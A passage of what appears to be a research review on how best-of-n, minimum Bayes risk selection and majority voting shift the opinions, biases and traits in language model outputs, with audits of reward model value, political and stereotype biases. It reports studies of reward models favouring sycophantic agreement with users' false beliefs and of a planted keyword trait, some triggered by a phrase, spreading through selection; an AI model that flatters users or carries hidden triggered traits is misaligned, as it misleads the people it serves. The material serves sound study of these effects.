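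Real metrics make it even easier for the hedge to be chosen, because they seldom give a perfect score to two differently worded answers on the same side. If answers with the same position average only 0.6, the threshold for $s$ falls from 1/3 to 0.2. A clear majority makes it harder for the hedge to be chosen. If 60 per cent of answers support, 30 per cent oppose and 10 per cent hedge, and answers with the same position get a perfect score, the hedge needs $s$ above 0.625.

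A hedged answer can also win when it is very rare. If 1 per cent of answers are hedged, the rest are split evenly between the two sides, and s = 0.6, the hedged answer has an expected utility of 0.604, against 0.501 for either side. It can win only if it appears in the pool, so the ceiling from best-of-n applies here too. At n = 16, about 15 per cent of pools contain a hedged answer. At n = 400, 98 per cent do, and the hedged answer nearly always wins. MBR selection can thus turn a position that the model almost never takes into its usual output.

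Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example in which the compromise is wrong. A customer's router keeps dropping its connection, and the prompt tells the model to reply with either troubleshooting steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR selection returned an answer that mixed the two.

To see how common the problem is, they built 3,000 pools of answers that fell into known groups, such as questions and statements, or lists and paragraphs. They then checked how often the overall winner would also have won within its own group. It did so in 36 per cent of cases with the similarity metric BERTScore and 48 per cent with BLEURT, another similarity metric.

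One of their remedies ignores similarities below a threshold, and another picks the largest group of answers and applies MBR selection only within it. On single-turn questions from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76 to 90 per cent, as judged by a language model. It made almost no difference on a second benchmark.

On contested questions, both remedies change the opinion expressed as well as the form of the answer. Setting a threshold above $s$ or choosing the largest group turns the three-position case back into a vote between support and opposition, which the hedge cannot win. Eikema and colleagues accept that an answer between the groups is sometimes right, for instance when it says that either of two options could be correct.

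### Bias and diversity

A varied pool seems a good thing for a rule based on consensus, but only some kinds of variety help. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, analyse how far the average similarity of a candidate lies from the quality a human would assign it. Let $\hat{u}_i$ be the human score of candidate $i$, $u_{ij}$ its similarity to sampled answer $j$, and $\bar{u}_i$ the average of those similarities. Then

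$$E_i\big[(\hat{u}_i - \bar{u}_i)^2\big] = \underbrace{E_{i,j}\big[(\hat{u}_i - u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{E_{i,j}\big[(\bar{u}_i - u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

"Bias" here means the average squared error of a single comparison, not a tendency to err in one direction. "Diversity" means how much the comparisons differ from one another.

Suppose one candidate has a human score of 0.6. If two comparisons both give 0.4, the bias is 0.04, the diversity is zero and the error is 0.04. If they give 0.4 and 0.8, the bias is still 0.04 but the diversity is also 0.04, so the two mistakes cancel and the error is zero. If they give 0.2 and 1.0, bias and diversity both rise to 0.16 and the error stays at zero, so the extra spread brings no benefit.

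A varied pool therefore helps when it makes the comparisons err in opposite directions, but not when every new answer pushes the score the same way or when the individual comparisons were already accurate. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that diversity must approach zero as bias does, and that bias and diversity share a component, so it is hard to raise one without raising the other.

Their experiments, which compared five ways of sampling the stand-ins on translation, summarisation and image captioning, fit this account. Plain sampling had the highest bias on all but one of the datasets, yet it sometimes gave the best results because its diversity was also high. However, they measured performance with the same metrics that chose the outputs, and estimated bias from human-written reference texts instead of human ratings. The experiments therefore show how bias and diversity behave, but are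 weaker evidence of whether readers would prefer the results.

The decomposition also concerns the accuracy of the scores, but an inaccurate score can still put the right candidate first. It doesn't carry over neatly to votes either. According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), when a verdict is either right or wrong, the effect of diversity necessarily depends on which answer is correct. More dissent helps if the majority is wrong and hurts if it is right. On a question with no correct answer, the theory gives no reason to call dissent helpful or harmful.

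### When the model repeats its mistakes

Consensus discards errors that differ from sample to sample, but it keeps an error that the model makes most of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used repeated votes from language models to decide whether work met each criterion on a list. On the one-fifth of criteria where a single verdict was usually wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5 per cent with one vote to 4.4 per cent with five and zero with nine. The researchers appear to have used the same nine verdicts to identify these criteria, which would make the zero inevitable, but the earlier decline matches the binomial formula.

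Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 per cent of the questions for one small model and 66 per cent for another. Average accuracy doesn't show these losses, because large gains on a few questions raised it from 34 to 37 per cent for the first model and from 27 to 31 per cent for the second.

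Samples mostly do not influence each other, and a stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to produce a confident wrong consensus even when every draw is independent. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between repeated answers to the same problem once they had accounted for its difficulty. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used some of each model's runs to estimate which wrong answers it preferred on a question, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement seen when the vote was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93 per cent on science questions but only 59 to 78 per cent on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the shortfall may not reflect the model itself.

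Reasoning before answering can strengthen that preference. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. On five benchmarks and at both model sizes, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one mathematics benchmark, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Voting didn't become less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems the model usually got wrong from 37 to 14 per cent. If reasoning concentrates opinions in the same way, which Althoubi didn't test, there would be no such offsetting benefit on contested questions, because they have no correct answer for the model to reach more often.

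Asking several different models is one way to counter repeated errors. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took twelve answers per problem from one Qwen model and compared that model's own majority with the verdict of a panel of four models from different developers. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the panel raised accuracy from 37 to 57 per cent. On graduate science problems, the gain was under three percentage points and could have been due to chance.

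Liu also measured how often the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect. This never happened on the competition mathematics, but it happened on 3 per cent of the science questions and 14 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Liu attributes the 14 per cent figure to MMLU-Pro's ten-option format, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower rate on the science test, which has only four options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Errors in a panel of the best models may therefore be less independent than the panel's size suggests.

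### When the utility misses the difference

Bertsch and colleagues point out that MBR selection inherits the weaknesses of its utility. It tends to choose shorter sentences when the utility is BLEU, which measures word overlap, and it lets through errors in names and numbers when the utility is barely sensitive to them.

Reversing an opinion, like getting a number wrong, can change very little of the text. "Compulsory voting would restrict freedom" and "compulsory voting would not restrict freedom" differ by one word, so a metric based on word overlap would rate them as close. Answers on each side then raise the other side's scores, and phrasing determines which side is selected. If the utility does not measure a trait at all, and the trait is unrelated to anything it does measure, selection does not change the trait's rate. Gendered wording might come close to this when "he" and "she" are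 the only difference between two translations. More often, a trait is associated with differences in length or style, and selecting on those differences changes the trait's rate.

Uniform wording is an advantage in itself. Suppose a model declines to take sides in 30 per cent of its answers, nearly always with the same stock sentence, and gives opinions in varied words in the rest. Let the average similarity be 0.9 between two refusals, 0.3 between two opinions and 0.1 between a refusal and an opinion. A refusal then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and an opinion has 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24. The method therefore selects a refusal even if all the opinions are on the same side, where a vote on the conclusions would select an opinion.

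### When a question has no single right answer

The formula treats the spread of a model's answers as uncertainty about one ideal answer. This assumption suits arithmetic, and it suits translation fairly well because most good translations of a sentence resemble each other. The spread of answers about compulsory voting may instead reflect a real division of opinion, which more evidence would not resolve.

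Suppose a model reproduced public opinion on a yes-or-no question perfectly, answering "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. The distance $W$ in Ichihara and colleagues' bound would be zero. If the utility counted only matching conclusions, the best answer by their standard would still always be "yes". A system that followed the rule without error would never express the minority view, while ordinary sampling would express it in 40 per cent of answers. Minority views can be lost this way even with an accurate model, an unbiased metric and a large pool, but whether users lose them to this extent in practice has to be measured.

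Kamigaito and colleagues' analysis makes a similar assumption by giving each candidate one human score. If half the raters rate a supportive answer 1 and the other half rate it 0, its score is 0.5, the same as a bland answer that everyone finds mediocre. Developers can still choose a utility that favours compromise, choose one that favours the larger camp, or return an ordinary sample so that each view appears at its base rate. They can use the mathematics to work out which answer each choice will produce, but not which choice is fair.

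## Audits: which values reward models prefer

The effect of best-of-n depends on which answers the reward model ranks highly. Researchers audit a reward model by comparing the scores it gives to prepared answers. A reward model "prefers" an answer only in the sense that it gives that answer a higher score. Audits take little compute because a language model doesn't have to generate a pool of answers for each prompt. Using prepared answers also lets researchers control how the answers differ.

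Most audits cover reward models that anyone can download. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) noted that no major lab had released one of its own. The results may therefore not hold for the reward models behind the best-known commercial assistants.

### One word for the greatest thing ever

Christian, Kirk and colleagues asked questions that call for a one-word answer and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

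Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model, here called the starting model, to output a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The answers were words that psychologists class as expressing agency (individual goals, such as "success" or "freedom") or communion (relationships, such as "love" or "friends").

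When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This reversal is good evidence that the scores reflect approval, because a model that merely favoured certain words would rank them highly whatever the question.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages of the two groups differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation. That is a moderate difference, with a lot of overlap. It is also only relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words even at the top of the Llama rankings. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

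The results were less clear for a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing in the world and as the worst. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher on both questions. These results are hard to call a difference in values, since approving of authority should lower its rank as the worst thing.

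### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit the difference between agency and communion, the starting models should already show it. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assign to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, in both the pretrained models and the versions later trained to follow instructions.

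They also compared the language models as if one had been trained from the other. The formula for reinforcement learning, solved for the reward, gives

$$\beta\,r(y) = \log\frac{p_\beta(y)}{p(y)} + \log Z$$

where $p$ and $p_\beta$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $\log Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. For any two models, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities therefore acts as the reward that would turn the first into the second. In practice, this ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues reduce the influence of such tokens by multiplying the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

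$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities under the first and second model. To check the measure, the researchers trained a Gemma model to answer with one of ten words about authority, and the measure ranked all ten highest. They then asked what reward would turn the original Gemma model into Llama. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

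The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used identical data and settings, so only the starting model differed. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

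More data reduced the remaining gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues tried 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and found that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference. That is more than the whole Skywork dataset, which its developer used to train one of the leading models in the audit. With 100,000 pairs, there was still a gap between Llama and a third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did.

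A large gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. The controlled runs were limited to small models and trained only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference.

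Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion using a model of polite speech from cognitive science. When they trained language models on feedback, the choice of starting model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback dataset or training method.

Preference data can also introduce biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports racial and gender bias in reward models with different architectures and attributes it to the datasets, since every architecture showed it, but the starting models could have shared the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the data more directly by training standard reward models on gender-biased preference labels, and the models largely reproduced the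 bias. This is compatible with reward models inheriting other leanings from their starting models. Raters seldom have to choose between love and freedom, so their judgments may do little to correct an inherited preference for one over the other, whereas a model trained on labels that consistently favour one gender learns to do the same.

### Political lean in models trained on facts

Inheritance may also explain an older result. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

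Reward models' preference for left-leaning statements could have come from raters' political opinions, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of pretrained models with public training data, and used four datasets of true and false statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the resulting model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

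Political content in the datasets does not obviously explain the result, because it made up at most about 2 per cent of any dataset and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared certain words, by training a basic model that uses only short word sequences. Shared wording may explain the result for the dataset written by language models, but not for the other three.

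The left lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models scored right-leaning statements higher. Some climate statements make factual claims, so a higher score for one side might partly reflect accuracy. That explanation works less well for labour unions, where much of the dispute is about what is fair.

Fulay and colleagues did not settle where the lean comes from, but suggested that models may learn during pretraining which topics are politically charged. Later work makes pretraining a more likely source. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones across the training datasets examined. On eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88). *The Neutral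 Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training left partisan structure intact inside a Llama 3.1 model, so a reward model built on an aligned model could inherit it.

The evidence is still indirect. The correlation is based on only eight issues and comes from a study of language models, not reward models. Christian and colleagues did use reward models in their controlled runs, but they measured agency and communion instead of support for left or right.

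### Whose opinions score highest

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with people's opinions, using two datasets. OpinionQA has 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. PRISM is a collection of conversations between people and language models that records who the people were. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then exponentiated the scores and scaled them to add up to one. Alignment measures how closely the resulting shares match a group's answers, from 0 (as far apart as possible) to 1 (an exact match).

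The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models, and a model that matched one group well tended to match the others well.

The scale of the scores may account for part of this. Suppose 60 per cent of the public answers "yes" to a question and 40 per cent "no". If a reward model scores "yes" 0.2 higher than "no", its shares are 55 and 45 per cent, and its alignment is 0.95 on the measure Elle used for OpinionQA. If every score were ten times as large, the shares would be 88 and 12 per cent and the alignment only 0.72. Best-of-n would make the same choices with either set of scores, because both rank "yes" first.

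Elle also found that the reward models largely agreed on which groups they matched best. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 on OpinionQA, where zero would mean no agreement. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and did worse on some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. A reward model that gives the answers nearly equal shares will most closely match groups whose members disagree with one another, whichever way those groups lean, so a close match with Southerners does not mean that best-of-n would return Southern opinions. People with extreme views probably disagree less among themselves, which may explain why the models matched them less well.

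In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of scale by recording only which of two answers scored higher. They had GPT-4o answer real users' questions with pairs of answers that leaned towards opposite sides of an item from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They then rewrote each answer in 16 styles to vary values and style separately. They scored the answers with two trained reward models and four general language models instructed to act as judges.

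The scorers strongly preferred secular answers, for example ones that gave God little importance. They also moderately preferred answers that put quality of life above economic and physical security. Of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents the researchers classified, 29 per cent held this combination of values, while 41 per cent held the opposite one. The scorers differed most on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. On some topics, including abortion, one of the two answers was merely more neutral, so part of the apparent moral preference could be a preference for neutral answers.

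Information about the user only partly corrected these preferences. In Elle's tests, adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt barely changed the older models' alignment with that group. Ghate and colleagues supplied a full profile of a user's values and tastes, and the best scorer then chose the answer that suited the user about 75 per cent of the time. Its accuracy exceeded 99 per cent when the profile contained only the relevant details, so the main difficulty was finding those details among about 200 statements.

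### Better benchmark scores and social bias

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model scores the better of two prepared answers higher. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether models that score well on RewardBench are also less biased. They audited 27 models, 24 of which had published benchmark scores.

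One of their tests, StereoSet, compares two continuations of a sentence. For example, after "My professor is a Hispanic man", one continuation says he came to the country illegally and the other says he is a legal citizen. The table shows results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, with the published log-odds converted into percentages.

| Stereotype about | Pairs | Model preferred the anti-stereotype |
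|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. The religion result is based on few pairs and could be due to chance. The gender result is part of a wider pattern. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none significantly preferred the opposite.

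Among the 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to answer questions of safety and morality more accurately (rank correlation 0.80). They also tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be due to chance). On WinoGender, a second test that changes only the pronouns in a sentence, the size of the gender bias was unrelated to the benchmark score (−0.09).

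Even the correlations for race and religion came mostly from differences between families of starting models. They disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same family. This fits the evidence for inheritance, although models in a family can also share preference data and training methods.

A single test can give a misleading picture of a model. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet of the five models studied in detail. Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. The Skywork model preferred the female version of a WinoGender sentence in 27 per cent of pairs, but in 39 per cent when the prompt explicitly asked it to complete the sentence.

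Avoiding stereotypes can also make a scorer worse at judging relevance. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which avoided them most strongly of the five, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 per cent of pairs. An explicit instruction to continue the text cut this to 13 per cent, but the model then slightly preferred stereotypes overall.

Other audits have found that reward models penalise language associated with particular groups. Christian, Kirk and colleagues report that the names of some groups, including "Black people" and "Jews", received unusually low scores, and suggest that training against harmful text may have caused this. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), an audit of 17 reward models, documents a bias against African American Language. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 for 12 biases, including gender and race, and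 finds it still highly susceptible to several of them.

### From a preference to a change in the output

An audit that compares pairs of answers comes close to measuring what best-of-2 would do. Let b be the base rate of a trait for one prompt. Let q be the share of mixed pairs, with one answer that has the trait and one that does not, in which the answer with the trait scores higher. The picked answer has the trait if both answers do, or if only one does and it wins:

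$$b^2 + 2b(1-b)\,q$$

In the StereoSet results above, gender stereotypes won 64 per cent of pairs. With q at 0.64, best-of-2 would raise a base rate of 50 per cent to 57, but a base rate of 1 per cent to only 1.3. The same audit result can therefore mean a noticeable change for one language model and almost none for another.

The calculation needs the value of q for answers that the language model would sample, but audits often use answers that it rarely or never gives. In Christian, Kirk and colleagues' search, one Gemma-based reward model gave "felicity" its second-highest score, and "sonder" scored above "wonder". Best-of-n can't return such words if the language model never samples them. Similarly, if a Gemma model nearly always answers "Love", a Llama-based scorer will rarely be able to pick "Freedom".

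Sampled answers also differ in more ways than matched pairs do. Suppose a reward model scores a secular answer 0.3 higher than a religious one of the same length, and adds 0.5 each time an answer doubles in length. An audit that matched lengths would find that the reward model prefers secular answers. But if the language model's religious answers were usually twice as long as its secular ones, they would score 0.2 higher, and best-of-n would make the output more religious. The covariance theorem covers this case because it uses the ranks of the sampled answers, regardless of what produced them.

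Such reversals are plausible because reward models respond strongly to style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with users in five high-quality reward models. Ghate and colleagues had the six scorers choose between an answer that matched a user's values and one that matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt included both preferences but no instruction about which mattered more, the scorers chose the answer with the preferred style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average.

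Matched pairs still help explain a change found by an experiment. If best-of-n makes answers more secular, the experiment alone doesn't show whether the scorer rewards secular views or something that tends to accompany them, such as length. An audit that holds length constant can distinguish between the two, which a developer needs to do before trying to correct the scorer.

Gaebler and colleagues directly tested how a reward model's political preference affects which answers it selects. They built a reward model with separate, adjustable weights for liberal and conservative argument, used it to pick the best candidate answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned three language models on the picked answers. The prompts and candidates stayed the same at every setting, so only the weights could change which answers were picked. As they raised the conservative weight and lowered the liberal one, all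 three models gave more conservative answers, even on topics left out of the training. However, they chose those weights to produce a shift, and a leaning that a reward model inherits from pretraining may be much weaker.

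## Experiments: what best-of-n does to a chosen trait

A reward model's bias affects users only if it changes which of the sampled answers a system returns. Researchers test this by running best-of-n on increasingly large pools of samples and counting how many of the chosen answers have a given trait, such as agreement with a user's false belief.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues first audited reward models and then tested whether the audit predicted the effect of selection. They took general-knowledge questions from a published sycophancy test, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, half with an instruction to support the user's stance and half with an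 instruction to put factual accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. The share was slightly higher when the user disputed a reply than when the user only suggested an answer.

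For the second step, the researchers switched to a different language model, a version of Llama 3 trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They sampled its answers without instructing it to agree or correct. As n grew, best-of-n returned more agreeing answers on prompts where agreement had scored higher in the audit, and fewer on the rest. The researchers plot these rates as curves without stating the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

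The audit's answers were written under instructions and split evenly between agreement and correction, so they cannot show how often a model would agree without those instructions. The instructions may also have changed the tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured the encouraging style of the agreeing answers, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The best-of-n test avoids the artificial split, but it used the same reward model as the audit. If ordinary agreeing answers also sound more encouraging, a preference for that tone could explain both results. Users would see more agreement either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

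The 30 to 40 per cent figure also does not mean that best-of-n makes a system more sycophantic overall. Suppose the model ordinarily agrees in 30 per cent of its answers to every prompt, and agreement scores higher on 35 per cent of prompts. If selection raises agreement to 60 per cent on those prompts and lowers it to 10 per cent on the rest, the overall rate falls from 30 to 27.5 per cent.

Sorting prompts by average score might not have worked, because best-of-n depends on the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where the average misleads. For example, suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to a correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, yet under the Bradley–Terry model the agreeing answers score 0.09 lower on average than corrections.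 Best-of-n passes over the absurd answers. If 20 per cent of ordinary answers agree, best-of-16 returns an agreeing answer 96 per cent of the time, even though the audit would have classed the prompt as favouring correction. The audit did predict the direction in the actual experiment, so most prompts were probably not this lopsided.

Shapira and colleagues attribute agreement's good scores to the raters, who may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because a person who holds a false belief then judges the answers that correct it.

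### When better answers carry the trait

Selection can also spread a trait that raters do not care about. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied language models whose better answers more often carried a planted trait. In the main experiments, the trait was use of the word "AI". A judge model ranked sampled answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for best-of-n.

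Some models showed the link between trait and quality mainly when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The table below gives results for the one model that showed it on all prompts. The last column gives the highest rate any scorer could have produced from the same base rate.

| n | Answers with the trait | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
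| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The rate stays fairly close to the ceiling throughout. If the base rate was the same on every prompt, the figure for n = 2 implies that the answer with the trait was chosen in about 90 per cent of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the versions with a trigger, increasing n from 1 to 16 raised the trait rate from about 20 to 60 per cent for a Qwen model and from 24 to 78 per cent for a Llama model.

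One might blame the reward model, which had learned from rankings of these same models' answers. Hahm and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with four outside reward models. They first audited each one on pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which used the keyword. All four usually preferred the answer without it. In the sampled pools, however, the answers with the keyword scored higher on average. (Scores are comparable only within a row.)

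| Reward model | Matched pairs won by the keyword | Mean score in pools, with keyword | Mean score in pools, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 24% | −6.3 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 14% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 13% | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| QRM | 30% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With all four reward models, the trait became more common as n grew, the opposite of what one would have predicted from the audit. Under the Skywork model, answers with the keyword scored about 4.5 points lower than answers with otherwise similar content. But in the pools, the answers with the keyword were so much better in other ways that they scored 31 points higher. Because best-of-n selects whole answers, it can make a trait more common even when the reward model doesn't favor the trait itself.

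Two further tests support this explanation. When the answers with the trait were only slightly better than the others, the rate still tripled, from 11.0 per cent at n = 1 to 33.2 per cent at n = 16. When quality and trait were unrelated, it did not rise. Hahm and colleagues also used SARM to pick answers from two models fine-tuned on general chat data, without the planted link between the keyword and better answers. SARM's bias against the keyword showed only without that link, and the share of answers with the keyword fell between n = 4 and n = 16, from 15.6 to 13.4 per cent for one model and from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent for the other.

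The reward models' preference for the trait agreed with human judgments of quality. Twenty people picked the best and worst of four answers to each of about 1,000 prompts. In 36 per cent of cases the best answer had the trait and the worst did not, while the reverse happened in only 1.3 per cent. A scorer that judged quality perfectly would therefore have spread the trait too. Hahm and colleagues show what selection does when quality is linked to an unwanted trait, but they leave open whether, and how often, such a link arises in ordinary training.

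### Bold text and lists

Formatting is a less contrived case, because ordinary models already use bold text and lists in some answers and not others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, sampled up to 256 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used four reward models to pick the best. They trained a baseline reward model on preference data after removing every example with bold text or lists. For the other three, they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer won.

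Bold text and lists both became more common as n grew, whichever reward model was used to select answers. With the reward model trained to favour both, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8 per cent at n = 1 to 51.9 per cent at n = 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

These increases are much smaller than one would expect from an audit of the reward model. On 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, this reward model scored the bold version higher 83 per cent of the time and the version with a list higher 80 per cent of the time. If the same rates held for sampled answers, and every prompt had the same base rate, best-of-2 would raise the share of bold answers to 59 per cent and the share with lists to 72 per cent, but even best-of-256 fell short of both figures.

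Differences between prompts probably explain part of the shortfall. A request for a recipe may nearly always produce a list, and a request for a one-word label almost never does, so selection can change little in either case. Sampled answers also differ in content, which may often affect the score more than bold text does. The baseline reward model showed the opposite mismatch. It scored the answer with a list higher in only 51 per cent of matched pairs, but best-of-n with this model still made lists more common. Perhaps answers with lists also tended to be more thorough, in which case lists became more common for the same reason as the keyword in Hahm and colleagues' pools.

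### The case that best-of-n changes little else

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They measure success by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a picked answer scores at least as high as an ordinary one. For best-of-n the win rate is $n/(n+1)$, or 89 per cent at n = 8. They then ask which distribution would achieve the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the base distribution. It multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to

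$$e^{cU}$$

where $U$ is the reward quantile and the constant $c$ depends on the KL allowed. Best-of-n uses $nU^{n-1}$ instead, but its win rate is never more than one percentage point below the optimum. The gap is widest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows.

In experiments on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, best-of-8 won most comparisons while barely changing the average length of answers. Gui and colleagues also trained a model to imitate best-of-8, using the best and worst of eight samples, and got similar results. Two common methods of training on preferences could match its win rate only with much longer answers, in some cases nearly twice as long.

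Best-of-n left other properties almost untouched in Gui and colleagues' experiment but more than doubled the rate of a planted trait in Hahm and colleagues'. The results differ partly because Gui and colleagues compare best-of-n with other ways of reaching the same win rate, whereas Hahm and colleagues compare it with ordinary sampling. Best-of-n can be the mildest of the available methods and still change a trait a great deal. Hahm and colleagues' results are compatible with this. In the version of their experiment where best-of-16 raised the trait rate to 60 per cent, reinforcement learning and direct training on preferences both raised it to about 100 per cent, although the methods were not matched for strength.

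Gui and colleagues measured only length and an estimate of KL divergence, not opinions, agreement with users or any other trait that expresses a value. They warn that policies with the same KL can behave very differently, and report that their KL estimates missed large changes in length. Even a low KL allows a large shift in values. Raising a trait from 45.4 to 97.2 per cent requires only 0.66 nats if nothing else about the answers changes, and best-of-16 can diverge by up to 1.84. So best-of-n can be almost optimal by Gui and colleagues' standard on the same pools where it makes a planted trait nearly universal.

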